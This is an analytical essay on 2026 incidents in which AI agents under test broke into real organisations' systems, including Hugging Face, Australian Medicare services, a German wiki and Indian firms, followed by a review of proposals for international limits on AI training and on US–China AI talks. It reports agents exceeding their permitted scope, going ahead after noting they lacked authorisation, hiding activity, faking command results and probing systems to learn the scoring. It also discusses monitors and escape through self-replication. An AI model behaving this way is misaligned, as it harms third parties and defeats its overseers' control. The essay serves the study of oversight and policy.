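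The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into part of OpenAI's internal network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

Agents running the same model behaved differently. Some wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part. One hesitated because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Testing that agent alone might have suggested that it would not attack.

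OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. One of its teams saw unauthorised messages and internet use in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. After the agents' activity crashed the software store, the security team rebuilt it in early July, and the rebuild erased the agents' message board. Testing resumed, and the agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company says this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

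### Other breaches during testing

An AI agent got into an Australian government system while researching medical spending for OpenAI, not during a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The company later confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public.

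Earlier in the year, OpenAI agents also took over a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to the researchers, as cited in a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), the agents used anonymity tools to hide their activity and may have tried to impersonate the site's administrators.

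On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

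AISI had an incident of its own in late July while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It told agents to attack simulated networks and gave them internet access to download tools. AISI found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). OpenAI (2026) attributes two of these actions to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Mythos 5 accounted for most of the total. In its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knew of no resulting harm.

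### How long the victims waited

The table gives the dates for six cases. The last involves Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and other developers.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer or tester knew | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before it became public, according to unnamed employees | Early September, from Reuters and outside researchers |
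| Medicare (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July, after signs from late May | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | AISI on 28 July, OpenAI on 3 August | By 4 August |
| Irregular's tests (OpenAI) | By 29 July | OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August |

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that they were its own agents.

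The Australian government did not notice the Medicare breach. OpenAI's security team recorded it 55 days after it happened, during a review of old test and training runs, and took another 29 days to report it. The report went to an email address for security tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

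Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and that this was a mistake. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email.

The same thing happened in India on 15 October. According to Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, the government's cybersecurity agency, Cert-In, announced that agents being tested had read personal data and confidential records at several Indian organisations. None of the organisations had detected the agents. Cert-In did not name the developers, but a senior official told The Indian Express that they were OpenAI and Anthropic (*IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic,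 OpenAI agents*).

### What the delays mean for public authorities

A government can't stop an attack, warn other likely targets or preserve evidence if it doesn't know about the attack. In the Medicare and Indian cases, the governments depended on foreign companies to find the breaches and choose to report them. The companies did report them, but OpenAI didn't disclose the German wiki incident until journalists asked. Nolan (2026) notes that no American law required OpenAI to disclose that incident, while EU rules require serious incidents to be reported within 15 days and the worst within two. According to Satter, OpenAI said afterwards that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

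A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the Medicare delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of 12 August, Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's systems, would have heard by 27 August instead of 10 September. The deadline would not have shortened the first 55 days, when OpenAI did not yet know about the incident. A duty to report what it discovers could also give a company a reason not to look. Governments would therefore also need to require developers to monitor agents during tests, keep the records and search them.

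Searching for incidents is expensive. In October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 chips to review some 50 petabytes of data. By then it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The number of known incidents depends partly on how hard each developer has looked, so a company with few confirmed cases doesn't necessarily have safer agents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites, which is more reassuring the more thoroughly it has searched.

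Authorities also need a way to check a developer's account. METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. But they had agreed with the company to leave out how well its safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. METR has since called for broader independent investigations, which The Decoder says would examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR and Redwood had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation, whereas air accident investigators can demand the records they need. Prosecutors have stronger powers, and in August Alabama's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena.

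### Whether the agents had aims of their own

Much of the evidence suggests bad tests and bad habits, with no sign that the agents were pursuing a purpose of their own. In Irregular's tests, the models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The name of a fictional target matched a real web address, so a model attacked a real website, apparently believing that it was part of the exercise. AISI hadn't told its agents what they could and couldn't do on the open internet. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI asked people to interpret its incident "with caution and nuance".

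Many of the break-ins were also easy. Kwon described the Australian ones as "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). In India the agents used passwords and keys the organisations had left exposed. These incidents arguably reveal as much about poor computer security as about AI.

Even the Hugging Face attack has a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI found that during earlier training, agents had sometimes earned rewards by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, which may have taught them to do it again. OpenAI then gave the agents tasks they couldn't solve and no good way to give up. Investigators found that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although more than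 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results. The fakes the investigators saw were obviously agents trying out the technique.

One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. A reader replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. That is plausible, but misunderstanding can't explain all of the agents' behaviour. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Others stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. The Medicare agent broke into a system while assigned ordinary research, so unsolvable hacking tests can't explain that case.

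Whether an agent exceeded its scope because of a learned shortcut or a hidden aim makes little difference to the victim, but it matters more to the developer because a shortcut is easier to correct. A developer can isolate its test systems properly, remove impossible tasks and reward a model for stopping when it gets stuck. OpenAI reran the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them.

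That is a large improvement, but developers run many agents. Suppose an agent attacks outside systems in one in ten runs without these protections and one in a thousand with them. A million runs would still produce a thousand attacks. In most runs, an agent would have much less reason to attack anything, so the real number should be far lower.

If an agent had a lasting aim of its own, it might behave well whenever it recognised a test, and developers would learn little from correcting the behaviour they saw. The July agents mostly wrote down their plans, so OpenAI's monitoring software could identify the attack afterwards. That software would be less useful against an agent that concealed its reasoning. For now, the sceptical explanation gives developers a better chance of fixing the problem. It is less reassuring about society's control of AI, because OpenAI did not know about the Medicare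 breach for 55 days even though its agent was probably just trying to finish an assignment.

### Agents that no developer can switch off

Once OpenAI identified its agents, it quickly stopped the tests, locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, paused some training and searched its records for other victims. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of detecting it. In every case in the table, a developer or tester controlled the computers running the model.

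If 1,200 agents running on a downloaded model did the same thing, the model's developer couldn't stop them or search their records. Their operator could still switch off the machines, but might be a criminal or might have left the agents running unattended. Each victim would then have to block the agents itself, as Hugging Face did, and victims that noticed nothing might never find out. In August, OpenAI expected many outside models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

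Self-replication would also be easier for an agent of this kind because it could download its publicly available weights instead of stealing them from a guarded server. Finding a computer to run the copy could still be difficult. Kimi K3 has run on 16 H200 chips, whose owner would probably notice if someone else was using them, but a smaller model could run on much more common machines.

None of the six cases involved downloaded weights, so none is an example of agents that their developer could not stop. It is less clear whether deliberate attacks have involved downloaded models. Cert-In found criminals using publicly available hacking software designed for AI agents, which cut the time from first entry to serious damage from days to hours. Such software can generally work with either a hosted or a downloaded model, and a victim may not be able to tell which the attacker used.

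Criminals have already used agents on a large scale. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a September campaign against users of the print-management program PaperCut that compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries. At one American high school, the attacker had administrator control of the network seven minutes after getting in, though most of the identified victims were less severely compromised. The same month, Spain's data protection agency was investigating a report that an agent had logged in to a system, found a flaw and reached personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*).

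The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that an autonomous agent tried in December to get cloud credentials from the AI company Perplexity, which blocked it, and that related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies. According to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026), David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, said that agents stole a company's data and encrypted its files within 14 minutes, and that the company noticed only about four and a half hours later. Nobody has independently verified his account.

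Organisations can prevent some of these attacks whatever model the attacker uses. Aryan reports that the agents in India exploited familiar weaknesses, such as passwords in published code and forgotten internet connections, but did so faster and more thoroughly than human attackers. When victims of the criminal campaigns fixed only some of their weaknesses, the attackers returned and attacked them harder.

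## Whether states could restrain AI development together

Better passwords and quicker patches make attacks harder, but they don't stop anyone from building more capable agents. A government can order its own companies to stop, but foreign rivals can carry on. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether the major governments could still restrain AI together if they decided they had to. He works at MIRI, which favours an international halt to progress towards superintelligence, but here he argues more narrowly that governments should keep the option open now, because several trends could remove it and some of those would be almost impossible to reverse.

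### A cap on training

Barnett bases his regime on the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, which includes the limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. States would ban any training run above a set amount of computation. To enforce the ban, they would move all clusters of AI chips above the 16-H100 limit into monitored data centres and check that nobody used them for forbidden training. They would track new chips from the factory so that only those data centres received them. They would also restrict research that could help someone build a dangerous model below the computation cap, and each state would let the others verify that it was complying.

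People could keep using existing models, so they would give up much less than under a ban on AI. But this works only if none of those models is what Barnett calls catastrophically dangerous. He defines the term broadly to include a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, one that could substantially help to develop such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. Leading developers are already trying to automate their own research, so this condition may not hold for long.

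Barnett claims that governments would need largely the same machinery to slow AI down or steer it, for example by requiring certain safety techniques. He is right when it comes to monitoring chips and data centres, since either policy requires knowing who is training what. But a halt is easier to verify than the use of safety techniques, because an inspector only has to establish that no large training run is taking place. To check safety techniques, she has to find out how the developer conducted each run, which means seeing many more of a rival's secrets.

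### Why training is easier to restrain than use

A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a handful of chips can run it. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and inspectors account for 99% of them. A training run that takes 100,000 chips three months would take the 10,000 missing ones two and a half years. But those 10,000 could run 625 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 at once. The inspectors could be fairly confident that nobody was secretly training a frontier model, but they could not tell whether anybody was running one.

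If a state had already trained a dangerous model, deleting it wouldn't solve the problem, because other copies might remain. During training, many machines hold copies of the weights, and the developer regularly saves snapshots. Even the largest open models fit on a portable drive, so inspectors could watch technicians wipe every machine in the building and still not know whether somebody had already taken a copy. Tamper-proof records would help, but an attacker can sometimes recover weights from a chip's physical behaviour, and the developer is in the best position to try.

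Barnett says that verifying the deletion of a model's weights is an unsolved problem. A government that deleted a model could not prove it, so its rivals would have to assume that the model still existed. They would then want to monitor every cluster able to run it, including small ones. He therefore thinks an agreement has to come before the first dangerous model.

### Four ways to lose the option

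Barnett lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder, in four groups, and rates how easily governments could reverse each of them.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Ways to fool chip monitoring |
| Training cap | More efficient methods; new kinds of AI, or much more computation at inference | Training spread across small clusters; failure of research limits | |
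| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without people | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes such as war | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Everything in the first column is knowledge or files, which people can copy and nobody can take back. The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and they aren't entirely consistent. He rates lost chips as "difficult" in the table, but says in the text that their widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

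Besides the risk of smuggling, a government that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand, and armies may refuse to let foreigners into their data centres. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because few factories make them and a new manufacturing process has historically taken decades to mature. If states stopped trusting the monitoring devices, their last resort would be to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. States would then also lose the use of existing models, which was supposed to limit what they gave up under the agreement.

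More efficient training would force states to keep lowering the cap. Developers might also learn to split a large run among many small clusters that the rules allow. States could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for the traffic between them. If that failed, they could require monitoring of smaller clusters, but would then have to inspect more people, as in Toner's uranium example. These problems also make each other worse, since the 10,000 missing chips that need two and a half years today would need only three months if training became ten times more efficient.

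The worst case for control is a dangerous model that can obtain its own computing power and copy itself. Barnett mentions a RAND report on extreme responses, such as setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere or shutting down the global internet. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded.

Barnett is more hopeful about politics. The United States and China lead in both AI and world affairs, so an agreement could start with them, and each could bring in its allies. Agreement would become harder if more countries could build frontier models, if the two went to war, or if people came to rely on AI, which is the difficulty Collingridge described. Barnett concedes that nobody can identify a point of no return for any of these changes, and concludes that governments should act before they have clear evidence.

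### Verifying limits on research

Research is much harder to detect than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate by Barnett that around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less than the capacity of eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in about four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to reach the frontier need to test them on more chips, which makes the researchers easier to find.

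Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help, and several have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Full-time government inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host can't refuse. No member has used that right, which suggests that governments are reluctant to accuse one another.

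Other mechanisms need technical work. An AI system could read a developer's code and report only whether it contained forbidden research, which would protect commercial secrets. But inspectors would have to know that the developer had provided all its code, and the AI would have to be competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the check. Polygraphs are not reliable enough to trust on their own. Barnett says that methods for distinguishing training from inference on a chip must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attack by a state.

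Some of the better mechanisms for detecting secret AI projects rely on human researchers, so they would lose much of their value if AI systems did most of the research. Scher thinks a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, which is few enough to monitor. If each person on a secret project had an independent 1% chance per year of exposing it, a project with 200 people would have a 13% chance of staying secret for a year. A project with 20 people and many AI systems doing research would have an 82% chance. The real chance of exposure varies greatly between countries, and the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed mostly hidden for years despite its size.

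Automation would also help inspectors in one way, because monitoring AI systems intrusively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people as intrusively.

Scher guesses that making such research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold improvement in training efficiency would take 21 years instead of two, assuming efficiency now improves threefold a year, the low end of estimates. At the high end, 60-fold a year, it would still take less than six years. Limits on research could therefore keep a cap useful for much longer, though Scher calls his estimate speculative, and criminal penalties would not deter an AI system from doing the research in secret.

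### The price of restraint

Barnett thinks the risks of continuing would probably outweigh the immediate losses from restraint, but he doesn't estimate either. People could still use existing models during a halt, but they would miss the benefits of better ones, such as earlier medical discoveries. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take decades to absorb a technology, the loss would be fairly small at first, because most organisations would still be learning to use the existing models. But they also reject the view of AI that makes a halt seem necessary, so they would see little reason to accept even a small loss.

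A government might also doubt the danger. Barnett admits that nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or measure well whether a trained model is too dangerous. He takes this as a reason for caution, but a sceptic could reply that the same ignorance would leave governments unable to tell when to lift a ban. Barnett's case for preserving the option of a ban is easier to accept, since a register of chips and a duty to report incidents would be useful even to a government that never banned anything.

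However, some of Scher's preparatory steps could do harm. He suggests that states limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer these buyers towards cloud services. A hospital that wanted to keep patients' records on its own machines would then depend on a few large companies and on the government that supervised them. Under a full agreement, officials could also interview scientists regularly and monitor their work computers, and prosecutors could treat some research as a crime. A government could abuse these powers against its critics. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve searches, but this would do more to protect the country from its rivals than to protect citizens from their own government.

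Cheating becomes more tempting when everyone else has stopped. A secret project might gain a few months' lead in a race, but under a cap its lead would grow for as long as it stayed hidden. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But the inspectors were counting missiles and bombers, which are much easier to find than eight chips and a few researchers.

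### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a way to restrain rival powers without a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to dominating the rest through AI, the others would sabotage its project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, attack its data centres physically. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The plan is attractive for governments that don't trust one another because it relies on means that major powers already have.

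Barnett also allows for military force to enforce an agreement, but only in extreme cases. He admits that leaders might be unwilling to commit to it, but he expects those worried enough to restrain their own developers to be willing to act against others too.

The AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. There are good reasons to agree. Governments would have to guess from outside how close a rival's secret project had come to dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. If there were a 5% chance each year that one side wrongly concluded the other was about to succeed, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 40%. A false alarm that led to a strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Even a successful attack might delay the rival by only months, because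 a developer with a saved copy of a partly trained model can resume training on other chips.

The threat of attack would also give each state a reason to hide its chips underground or spread them across many sites, which would make a later agreement harder to verify. And the threat can only restrain projects large enough to find. An attacker could easily find a cluster of 100,000 chips but couldn't destroy every copy of a published model.

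### Calls for a slower pace

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too. These evaluators could resemble the resident inspectors on Scher's list, but a company that lets them in by choice can presumably also ask them to leave. Anthropic could not take the other two steps alone, because they depend on competitors and governments.

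On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and no Chinese company signed it.

Some Americans want much stricter limits. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the sabotage proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang had warned that humanity could lose control of AI. The same month, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

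### The dialogue and the incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments announced this in nearly the same words. Neither government promised to limit AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI to China, because the United States was at least a year ahead.

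Diplomats call such arrangements confidence-building measures. They reduce the risk of misunderstanding without restricting what either side may build. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites an example from the researcher Christopher LaRoche. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents got into the Australian system, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A prompt warning might prevent retaliation.

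But a government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI took 12 weeks to report the Medicare breach, and during that time a channel between Washington and Beijing could have helped only if one of the governments had found the intrusion itself. It is also unclear what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

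US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out a more useful aim on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If both governments learned to test for the same dangers, they would find it easier to agree later on which models were too dangerous to build. They would not have to reveal how their own models performed.

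### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its controls on rented chips. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese government's account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

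The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

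In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, but he did not say whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because an outside observer could not tell a strike that an officer approved after one second from one that nobody approved.

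Trump seemed to become slightly more open to restraint. Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026) that after the summit Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He did not describe the rules. Bessent insisted that the military understanding did not affect the race and said the United States had to stay ahead in it.

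The Shenzhen meeting did not replace the AI dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first round in September, and that officials had confirmed the next for 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place or what it achieved. Three days before it was due, the commentator Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

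None of these arrangements caps training, counts chips or lets one country's inspectors into the other's data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Barnett suggests that the two governments start with less than a treaty, by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and reporting on what their unreleased models can do. Disclosing the locations should reveal little new, since satellite images and power supplies already show where many large sites are. The reports on unreleased models would be more useful, but each government would need some way to check the other's.
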